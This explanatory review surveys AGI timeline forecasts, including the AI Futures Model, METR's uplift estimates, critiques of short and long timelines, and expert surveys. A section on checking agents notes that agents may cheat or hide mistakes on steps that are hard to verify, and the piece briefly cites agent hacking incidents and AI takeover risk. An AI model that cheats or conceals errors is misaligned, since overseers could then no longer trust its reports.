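Anthropic's three newest internal models came a month or two apart, which suggests that waiting for training runs is not yet a severe constraint. However, companies can overlap runs, so the gaps don't show how long each one took. The delay should barely affect the date of AC, since the loop is still fairly slow before then. It would mainly add months between AC and TED-AI.

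### Tasks that are hard to grade

Judgement is harder to train than coding, partly because feedback on it arrives slowly. If it takes six months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, a company gets two rounds of feedback a year, even if it tries many directions in parallel. Experts may also disagree about the result.

This could open a wide gap between kinds of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to reach a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Yet he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, almost double his earlier figure. A very long time horizon on such tasks would therefore be weak evidence that AI could soon do the rest of the work.

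Benchmarks may hide the gap, because they favour easily graded tasks, as training does. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) says that using benchmarks to predict job automation is fundamentally flawed, even with GDPval, an OpenAI test of realistic work tasks that hundreds of experts helped to build.

How much scarce data would delay AGI depends on how well skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to long projects. If they carry over completely, there is no delay. If AI has to learn from long projects directly, the training compute required looks closer to Cotra's long-horizon anchor than to her short-horizon one, and at recent growth rates those are about seven years apart. The success of models trained mainly to predict the next word supports the view that skills carry over. Lifland expects data to lengthen timelines only "a bit", mainly if AI-generated data turns out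 to be unreliable.

### Research taste

When AI can write all the code, choosing what to try (research taste) becomes a larger share of the remaining work. Anthropic's April 2026 document on Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, said the speed-up was mainly in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". In the first example, AI can't speed up a fifth of research. If that fifth is taste, then taste accounts for the example's eleven-month delay.

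Research taste also affects how much a shortage of compute slows progress. Lifland estimates that the researcher with the best taste gets about four times as much out of the same experiments as the median researcher. AI with that level of taste would partly make up for scarce chips, while AI that chose experiments badly would waste them on a large scale.

The evidence on current models' research taste is mixed. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI's research taste, Claude Opus 5 was level with human experts, so Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves. But METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful. P-Zero used tasks with checkable answers, where one would expect AI to do best, and designing a useful evaluation is closer to what a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must do. AC doesn't require research taste, so poor taste would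 delay SAR more than AC.

### Agents that need checking

Checking and redoing the work of unreliable agents uses up some of the time they save. Suppose an agent does a task that would take a researcher an hour, while the researcher works on something else. The researcher then spends 6 minutes checking the result, and one time in five has to do the task by hand. The task takes 18 minutes of the researcher's time on average, so the speed-up is 3.3x, however fast the agent works. If the agent failed only one time in sixty, checking could still take no more than two minutes for the speed-up to reach the 20x that Kokotajlo associates with AC.

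Agents that cheat or hide mistakes take even more work to check, since a quick look is not enough to catch them. Cheating is also most likely to go unnoticed on the steps that are hardest to check.

This drag has existed all along, so past trends in coding uplift already include it. It justifies a later forecast only if it gets worse relative to AI's technical skill, which Halstead considers plausible. His model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found that too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because the drag might get worse and partly to allow for unknown problems. If AGI must complete month-long tasks with 99% reliability, the time-horizon trend suggested a delay of two to two and a half years.

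Dangerous failures could cause a longer delay. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express. The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown in its forecast dates.

### Erdil's case for two decades

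Most of the best-known arguments for long timelines date from 2025 or earlier, and many forecasters have since moved their dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks prominent forecasters' median dates for the automation of most cognitive work. Several forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. That comparison excludes people who made no new forecast in those months, and they may have seen no reason to change.

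*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives the most detailed argument for longer timelines. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, had a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

He starts from revenue. American workers earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. He scales this up to the world, allowing for countries that have fewer such jobs, and gets about $20 trillion. He takes this as the revenue at which AI would have automated remote work. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its average rate, it would reach that level in seven to eight years.

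Erdil expected AI growth to slow. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom. In his preferred curve for AI, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes one year, seven doublings would take 26 years, compared with seven years at a constant growth rate.

He put less weight than most on the software feedback loop. He thought that automating AI research would be about as hard as automating remote work in general, and that compute and data would limit what extra researchers could achieve. He gave only a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

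The third part of Erdil's argument rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at jobs such as online research. Evolution prepared the human brain better for the tasks that remain to be automated, so he expected AI to need at least as much compute as a brain to do them. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had about as much compute as 4 million brains.

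Events since then have gone against parts of this case. He did not expect algorithmic progress to speed up substantially before AI had automated much of the economy, but METR's central estimate is that its pace has already doubled at one company. That is still far short of the tenfold acceleration he gave a 10% chance. The slowdown in revenue growth has not happened either, at least at Anthropic, whose annualised revenue grew tenfold a year for several years.

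Compute has also grown quickly. By the end of 2025 the world had about 15 million H100 equivalents, each performing roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If that total kept tripling every year, it would match the combined computing power of 8 billion human brains in about 2031. Erdil himself projects ten times that much AI compute in 2045. Tripling every year would require trillions of dollars a year in investment, so the date could easily slip, but the calculation alone no longer implies a wait of two decades.

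Erdil disagrees with short forecasts partly because he is forecasting a different milestone, the automation of all remote work. That would take enough chips to replace hundreds of millions of workers, while AGI only has to be able to do the work. A company could have an AI as capable as any remote worker but only enough chips to run a few million copies. People also quote an even longer forecast of his, 30 to 35 years, but *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* shows that this is for US economic growth above 5% a year, which could happen long after AGI.

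### Karpathy's decade and the limits of language models

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. He thought agents lacked several things an employee has, including the ability to keep learning on the job. He also drew on his years at Tesla, where self-driving cars worked in demonstrations long before they were reliable enough to sell. In his experience, each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, took about as much work as the one before.

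In Ord's failure-rate model, each additional nine of reliability on tasks of a given length requires a tenfold increase in the 50% time horizon, or about 3.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, one nine takes a little over a year, and four take less than five years. Karpathy's estimate of a decade therefore depends on some further source of delay, such as slower progress on reliability or a missing ability that current training can't supply. Progress on reliability may indeed be slower, since the 80% time horizon implied by OpenAI's records of its researchers' tasks barely rose from March to October 2026.

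The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that language models will lead to AGI. In an October 2025 talk, which he posted online in March 2026, he argued that they imitate their training data and fail on problems unlike it, a weakness of neural networks that he first wrote about in 1998. He thinks the gains from scaling can end, as Moore's law did, and pointed to the disappointing releases of Llama 4 and GPT-5. He says the human mind has many specialised parts, so he favours hybrid systems and narrow ones such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures.

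His evidence on scaling has held up poorly, because the Epoch Capabilities Index has stayed on its trend since GPT-5. His point about unfamiliar problems is harder to dismiss, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, partly agrees with it. According to R&D World, Brockman calls current models "very jagged", meaning they are superhuman at some tasks but fail at basic ones. He still expects AGI within a couple of years, because he thinks even the weakest abilities will soon be good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer. The two disagree about whether AI's weak points improve along with its strong ones, which can't be determined from a benchmark average.

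Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long made the related argument that predicting text does not give AI a good enough model of how the world works. He thinks AI should learn to predict the consequences of actions, largely from video and other sensory data. Companies now also train language models by trial and error and give them tools, which has made the boundary between the two approaches less clear. Some of his examples also concern the physical world, which matters less for a milestone that covers only intellectual work.

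Neither argument produces a date. If AGI needs a method that nobody has found, trends in current systems don't show when somebody will find it. A forecaster who gives this possibility a one-in-four chance, and expects the discovery to take decades, reaches a 50% chance of AGI only when their trend-based forecast reaches 67%. If that forecast rises by 12 percentage points a year, their median date moves about 17 months later. Their 90% date moves much further, because the trend alone can never take them past 75%.

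### Slow adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their argument is mainly about how slowly inventions are adopted. Businesses have to find uses for an invention, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators, and they move especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign production around them.

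This is compatible with a short forecast for AGI as a capability. An AI could match people at most intellectual work in 2028 and still do only a small part of that work in 2038. The two views conflict more directly over how much capability tests show about real work. Newsroom America reported that Kapoor welcomed METR's addition of open-ended tasks in November 2026 and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

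Forecasters with short timelines reply that AI companies don't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. These companies build the tools, use them in their own research and can reorganise quickly, so the feedback loop could run while hospitals and banks are still testing older models.

But AI companies depend on customers and investors to pay for their chips. If adoption lags so far behind capability that investment stalls, compute growth will slow and AGI will arrive later. In the earlier example of such a slowdown, four years of progress took six to nine years.

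## How one model combines the parts into a date

Compute growth, time horizons, coding uplift and the software feedback loop affect one another, so a forecaster who extrapolates only one has to guess how the others will change. The AI Futures Model simulates them together. The AI Futures Project introduced it in December 2025 to replace the model behind *AI 2027*, and the forecasters use its output as the starting point for their own dates.

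### The simulation

The model follows the leading AI company through time in small steps. The forecasters supply projections of the company's computing power and staff. At each step, the model works out how much coding the company gets done and how many experiments it can run with that coding and its chips. It then multiplies the experiments by the skill with which the company chooses them:

Research effort = experiments × research taste

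Research effort improves the software, with diminishing returns, as in the growth equation for the feedback loop. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, which makes the company's AI more capable. At the next step, the AI does more of the coding and chooses better experiments.

Suppose AI doubles the company's coding labour while its chips stay the same. If coding and compute combine as in the equal-weights formula with σ = 0.5, the company can run 1.33 times as many experiments. If AI also makes the company 1.5 times as good at choosing experiments, research effort doubles.

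Until an Automated Coder (AC) arrives, most of AI's contribution comes from coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as capability grows. The AI Futures Project set this curve to level off above 100%, so that it crosses 100% at a finite level of capability. If it levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always be better at a few important tasks, which the forecasters consider unrealistic.

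Once coding is no longer scarce, research taste matters more. Each forecaster estimates how quickly AI's taste improves with capability. On the model's scale, the August 2026 median estimates were 3 for Kokotajlo, 2.69 for Halstead and 2.3 for Lifland, so taste improves about 30% faster in Kokotajlo's version than in Lifland's. They agree more closely about human researchers, estimating that the best one gets 4 to 4.35 times as much out of the same experiments as the median one.

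Once the company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), it no longer needs human researchers. The pace of progress then depends on whether r is above 1, how many chips the company has, and how long each new model takes to train.

One simulation gives one date. To get a probability distribution, each forecaster specifies a range for every uncertain input. The program then draws a value from each range, runs the simulation, and repeats this thousands of times. If 3,000 of 10,000 runs reach AC by the end of 2027, the forecast probability of AC by then is 30%.

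Because AI already speeds up research, the model can easily count its help twice. Until the August update corrected the error, the code treated today's pace as the pace people would achieve without AI. Suppose time horizons double three times a year while effective compute, with AI's help, grows 20x a year. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then brings 2.3 doublings. If the calculation uses growth of only 15x, the result is 2.6 doublings per tenfold increase, and time horizons grow too fast when the model later simulates growth of 20x. For a threshold ten doublings away, this brings AC forward by about four months.

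### Three ways to set the requirement for AC

The date of AC depends heavily on how much effective compute the model requires for it. Since August, the forecasters have set this requirement in three ways, using time horizons, revenue and coding uplift.

With time horizons or revenue, the forecaster chooses the value that an AC implies, and the model converts it into effective compute.

Uplift works differently, because the simulation already produces an uplift figure at every level of capability. The forecaster supplies today's uplift and its growth rate, which together fix the shape of the automation curve. If uplift is growing quickly, the coding tasks that AI can't yet do must require only slightly more capability than the ones it can. The program then finds the point on the curve where a company would rather have only AI coders than only human ones. This calculation produces the uplift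 at AC, which the three-parameter model takes as an input.

All three forecasts give uplift the most weight. The forecasters find it easier to estimate the uplift an AC implies than the revenue or time horizon, and they expect uplift minus 1 to stay closer to an exponential than the time horizon does. The time horizon's advantages are that METR can measure it and that it reflects coding skill more directly than revenue does.

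The model runs each method separately and takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Suppose a forecaster puts half the weight on uplift and a quarter each on time horizons and revenue. If uplift gives AC a 60% chance by the end of 2028, time horizons give 50% and revenue gives 30%, the combined chance is 50%. The final distribution keeps the disagreement between methods, which averaging the three median dates would hide.

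### Adjustments by hand

The forecasters then adjust the result for things the model leaves out. In August, Kokotajlo moved the AC date one month earlier and narrowed his distribution slightly. Lifland and Halstead moved the date later, though Lifland made a smaller allowance for mistakes than he had with the group's previous model.

Halstead also noted that the compute projections were from December and that he now expected companies to spend more. That is a reason to predict an earlier date, but he judged that the unknown problems outweighed it.

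The adjustments for the period after AC mostly shorten the forecast. The model doesn't include AI that designs better chips or helps to build them, so Lifland shortened his estimate of the time from AC to later milestones. In each run, Halstead limited the time from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) to two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. So in half of the runs, TED-AI arrives within five years of AC whatever the simulation produces.

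These adjustments are explicit, and readers can undo them, but they make it hard to test the model by its track record. If a date turns out wrong, the error may be in the simulation, the inputs or the adjustments.

### The first model and titotal's critique

The model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly harder than AC. It relied partly on extending METR's time-horizon trend and gave substantial weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

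In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection was that with such a curve, the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. An AI that starts with a time horizon of one hour reaches a work-year in 27 months. An AI that starts at one second, a horizon 3,600 times shorter, gets there only nine months later, in 36 months. With a constant doubling time, the gap would be almost four years.

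Titotal also argued that the accelerating curve fitted past measurements poorly, and questioned how much AI speeds up research in the model before coding is fully automated. The blogger Nostalgebraist added that the model gives no reason to expect an intelligence explosion soon to anyone who did not already expect one.

The forecasters discussed the critique with titotal privately and also replied in public. They defended the curve on conceptual grounds, arguing that an AI that can do tasks of any length has no finite time horizon. They pointed out to another critic that intuitive estimates are common in forecasting, including in intelligence analysis. Kokotajlo told a reader that the team had mostly finished writing *AI 2027* before METR published its graph, so the trend had not determined their views.

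That last reply supports Nostalgebraist's point. The model reflected what its builders already thought, which makes it useful for inspecting their assumptions but gives little independent reason to believe the date. Lifland did not fully trust it either. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and his own was 2030.

### How the medians moved

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
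|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI, meaning TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | 2032 | Less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

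The April 2025 row can't be compared directly with the next one, because TED-AI is much harder to reach than AC. The AI Futures Project reported in December that its new model's forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than the old model's. Kokotajlo's date moved less. A reader described the change as a shift from 2027 to 2031, and Kokotajlo replied on the project's blog that for him it was "more like from 2027 to 2029".

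The main reason for the change was the issue titotal had raised about early speed-ups. Suppose reaching AC would take eight years at the 2025 pace of progress. If AI doubles the average pace along the way, AC arrives in four years, but if AI raises it by only 20%, AC takes almost seven.

Many other people pushed their forecasts back during 2025 as they realised how uneven AI's performance was, according to Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report. His comment is reported in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which draws on the *Guardian*.

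By April the forecasters had changed direction and shortened their timelines. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their TED-AI dates moved about a year and a half earlier. Both men had previously assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. After METR revised its measurements and tested newer models, Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he required for AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

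Going from a time horizon of an hour and a half to one of three work-years takes 12 doublings, or five and a half years at the old rate and four at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one work-year saves another six months. Together, the two changes save about two years in this simple calculation. Kokotajlo's median moved by less, about 18 months, because his model already assumed that later doublings would be faster.

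The update gives some weight to what people at AI companies believe. Some researchers there expected automated research even sooner than the forecasters did, and had not backed down. The forecasters reason that if nobody at these companies expected AC by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favour. The argument is valid, but the evidence is weak because people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join these companies and to speak up.

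In August both medians moved forward by about another half year. The forecasters called this a small change and said their evidence was noticeably better.

### Grading *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* describes events month by month, so its writers can compare the scenario with what has happened and estimate how fast real events are moving relative to it. In April they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August they estimated 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

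When the scenario came out, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that readers might think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. A pace below 100% therefore doesn't mean that progress has been slower than the forecasters expected.

To get a date, the forecasters lengthen the rest of the scenario's timeline to match the slower pace. They calculate that AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates put AC about 20 months into the original timeline, since 20 months of events take 27 months at 75% speed and 33 months at 60%. Over the range of 70–90%, AC would arrive between February and August 2027.

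The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The forecasters themselves estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that date. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that company revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it.

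Both measures are relevant. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the events after AC in *AI 2027* depend on AI speeding up research, and that measure was far behind. The project now thinks it overestimated how much AI was helping at the start of the story, which it says explains part of the shortfall.

The August score is also not strictly comparable with the April one. The forecasters dropped some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025, and began to grade public and internal models separately. They call these changes minor, but some of the rise from 65% could come from them.

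They also graded predictions about events that can't be measured on a scale. The scenario was right that coding would become the main story of early 2026, and approximately right that Chinese models would be about six months behind. It was wrong that China would by now have merged its AI projects into a single national effort. It also predicted that the leading company would be secure against skilled criminals and disgruntled staff, but the forecasters think no AI company is that secure today.

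### Whether agreement between methods is evidence

Kokotajlo was struck in August that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him almost the same date for AC, and that the scaled-up *AI 2027* story gave a similar one. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and he took the agreement as a reason to be more confident.

How much more confident he should be depends on how independent the methods' errors are. If each of the three methods has a typical error of two years and the errors are independent, averaging reduces the typical error to 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to about 1.9 years, so the second and third methods add almost nothing.

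The three methods' errors are probably highly correlated. All three use the same simulation and compute projections, and differ only in how they set the requirement for AC. Their evidence also overlaps. Anthropic's revenue and the figures from its staff surveys rose with the same few models, and METR measured time horizons for several of those models.

The same person also chose the inputs for every method. The AI Futures Project says in a footnote that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift inputs.

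A comparison of the three forecasters suggests that inputs matter more than method. Kokotajlo's three methods gave similar dates, but his AC median was 26 months earlier than Lifland's, even though both used the same model and methods. In a better test, people who disagree about timelines would each set the inputs for one method without seeing the resulting dates.

The agreement turned out to be weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate. Within three months, METR published an estimate to which even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance.

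### The November forecasts

METR's central figures imply that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Lifland and colleagues say this is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Earlier in the year, they had put the research speed-up at 17% of the scenario's prediction. Such a large change suggests that the speed-up is very hard to estimate, even if much of the change was real.

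The forecasters used several simple extrapolations to estimate when SAR would arrive. They also returned to their full model.

| Method | Date of SAR | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertain inputs | Automation brings no further acceleration |
| Self-reported speed-up of research labour keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 | Workers' reports are accurate |
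| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | Late 2027 | Automation brings no further acceleration |
| Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds more speed-up than the last | December 2027 | Workers' reports are accurate |
| The same | July 2027 | AI gave no meaningful help until 12 months ago |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | A software-only singularity happens |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) | AI speeds up progress 1.7x in November 2026 |

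In the fourth method, AI's help with research grows by some factor with each point on the index. That factor must have been rising, because with a constant factor AI's help could not have reached METR's estimate so soon. The forecasters assume that the factor will keep rising in a straight line. If AI gave no real help a year ago, all of the growth happened within twelve months, so the line is steeper and SAR comes five months sooner.

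Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress slows, or if METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates move later together. Davidson's model depends less on that evidence, but it gives a date only if software progress is self-reinforcing, which is a large part of what long-timelines forecasters dispute.

To get the last date, the forecasters kept their inputs from August and discarded every simulated run that did not match METR's estimate. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, fewer than 4% of runs have a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. In the remaining runs, the random draws happened to produce fast progress. AI in these runs already has the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and the runs include the further acceleration that the simpler methods leave out, so their median date for SAR is several months earlier.

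The forecasters then added a second condition, that AI's speed-up was 1.2x in May 2026, which moved the forecast later. The extra speed from AI would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every three and a third months. That is still slower than in a typical run that met only the first condition, in which AI helped less in May and then improved more abruptly.

Filtering is a standard way to update a model, but it is risky here because it uses the model in the region its builders had least reason to check, and because several features of the surviving runs may be wrong. For instance, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which is hard to reconcile with the AI having the research taste of a median researcher.

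Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate also treats that estimate as certain. Suppose the August model was right to give a speed-up of at least 1.7x a 4% chance, and that METR was ten times as likely to report 1.7x when the true speed-up was at least that large as when it was smaller. The probability that the speed-up is at least 1.7x is then 29%, whereas keeping only the matching runs treats it as 100%.

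A forecaster can avoid that conclusion by deciding that the 4% was too low. Lifland and colleagues largely did this. They examined possible causes of the error, including wrong inputs and mistakes in the model's structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. Their overall forecast is also less precise than the filtered model. They say SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

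Lifland's forecast changed the most. Thezvi quotes him as saying his previous median for SAR was around 2030. Kokotajlo had already given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his forecast changed less.

### Reactions

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but still puts the probability of SAR in 2027 below 50%. On his blog, thezvi, he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than one possibility. He points out that when progress accelerates, a small difference in its rate moves the date a lot. He also thinks many forecasters were correcting an earlier mistake, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar speed-up for months. If he is right, METR's report contained less new information than the size of the revisions suggests.

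Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, sees "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if development does not slow down (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He gave his view in three lectures in Toronto and in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

Christiano's forecast is closer to the AI Futures Project's than it may look. He is describing AI that is much better than people at almost everything, while TED-AI only has to match top experts, and the project's forecast covers a period about a month and a half longer. These differences should make his probability lower even if he agreed with the project about everything else.

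Christiano does not derive his figures from a model. In the lectures reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said of the risk of an AI takeover that "any number we give is an expression of someone's subjective opinion". *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (Infobae, 2026) reports that he had raised his probability of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds in two months, based on data in which he had low confidence.

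Christiano's reasons included METR's report and a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI completed fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably a year ago and now completes around 40%. He also cited mathematics, where he thinks AI achieved more in October than the field had in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his argument that machine learning resembles mathematics and could see similar gains, although it is messier and depends more on compute. Those two differences are the main reasons others give for expecting a slower feedback loop. Christiano accepts that progress can't continue at this pace forever, but sees no evidence that it will slow within four years.

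In an essay quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. That level of ability is close to the definition of TED-AI, but his date is two or three years later than the AI Futures Project's.

These reactions are not independent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people who forecast such risks as a small world, and notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Most of them are also responding to the same report, whose main evidence they can't see. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion told readers that it "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. Mother Jones found that most people who worry about these risks still think the extreme ones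 are a few years away.

Naam replied in more detail in November. He praised METR and the AI Futures Project for doing their best when nobody had data on real work, but argued that such data now exist and that forecasters should use them. From OpenAI's records, he estimated an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, about one twelfth of what METR measured for Mythos. If Kokotajlo's method started from Naam's figure instead of METR's and still required one work-year, AC would take three and a half more doublings, or 14 more months.

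But Kokotajlo set his requirement on METR's tasks knowing that they are cleaner than real work. If he requires an AC to manage a year-long task on METR's tests because real projects are harder, he has already allowed for some of the gap, and adding 14 months would count that part twice. Naam's evidence that the gap is growing is a stronger objection, because a fixed requirement on METR's tests would then correspond to less and less real work.

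## Surveys, forecasting panels and base rates

The AI Futures Project's dates depend on what a handful of people think drives AI progress. Surveys and forecasting panels pool the judgement of hundreds or thousands of people, who can reason in any way they like. Base-rate methods use how often long research efforts of this kind succeed, without considering what AI can do today. Most of these methods give later dates than the models, so it matters how well the people behind these methods have predicted AI so far.

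### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round it emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2042, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

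AI Impacts published this result in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, the month OpenAI released o1, so respondents had seen almost none of the progress that followed. The sample also contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Both problems probably make the date later than it would be in a new, representative survey.

The median answer to the survey's other headline question, when all occupations will be fully automatable, was 2098. The table compares answers to the two questions over the last three rounds.

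| Survey | All tasks | Wait | All occupations | Wait | Ratio of the waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 years | 2164 | 142 years | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years | 4.1 |

The gap has shrunk from 105 years to 56, but the forecast wait is still about four times as long when the question asks about occupations instead of tasks. The ratio is similar in the early part of the distribution. In 2023 the researchers gave a 10% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2027 and a 10% chance that they could do all occupations by 2037, which are waits of 4 and 14 years. The stable ratio suggests that the wording consistently changes what people imagine, and that the gap is not just due to careless answers.

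*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says the date for occupations is later because full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. But AI Impacts asked when occupations would become automatable, not when businesses would automate them, though some respondents may well have been thinking of deployment. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

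The single date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. For example, if three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2042 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50%, so the group's date is 2042. If the most sceptical researcher says 1% instead of 10%, the average falls to 47% and the group's date moves later. The date would not change if the analyst used the median instead of the average.

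Expert surveys have moved to earlier dates, and changes in wording don't explain the shift. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents and kept almost all of the questions from 2016 and 2022. The median date for all tasks was 2061 in 2016 and hardly changed by 2022, then moved 12 years earlier in one year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported an older poll in which experts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The newest survey is at the early end of what experts were predicting more than a decade ago.

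A looser definition gives much earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought such a system already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the median answer is a little over two years away. The sample is small, and "a wide range" of tasks is far from all of them. More than half also thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

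### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people new questions every month or so, so researchers can check their forecasts and see who changes their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covered 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks, so most of them do not build AI for a living.

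The panel gave its AGI forecasts in the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100. The superforecasters' conditional median was 2047, only three years earlier than the experts' 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute's main definition of the milestone sets the threshold at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A forecaster with the footnote in mind should give a later date, because that milestone is harder to reach.

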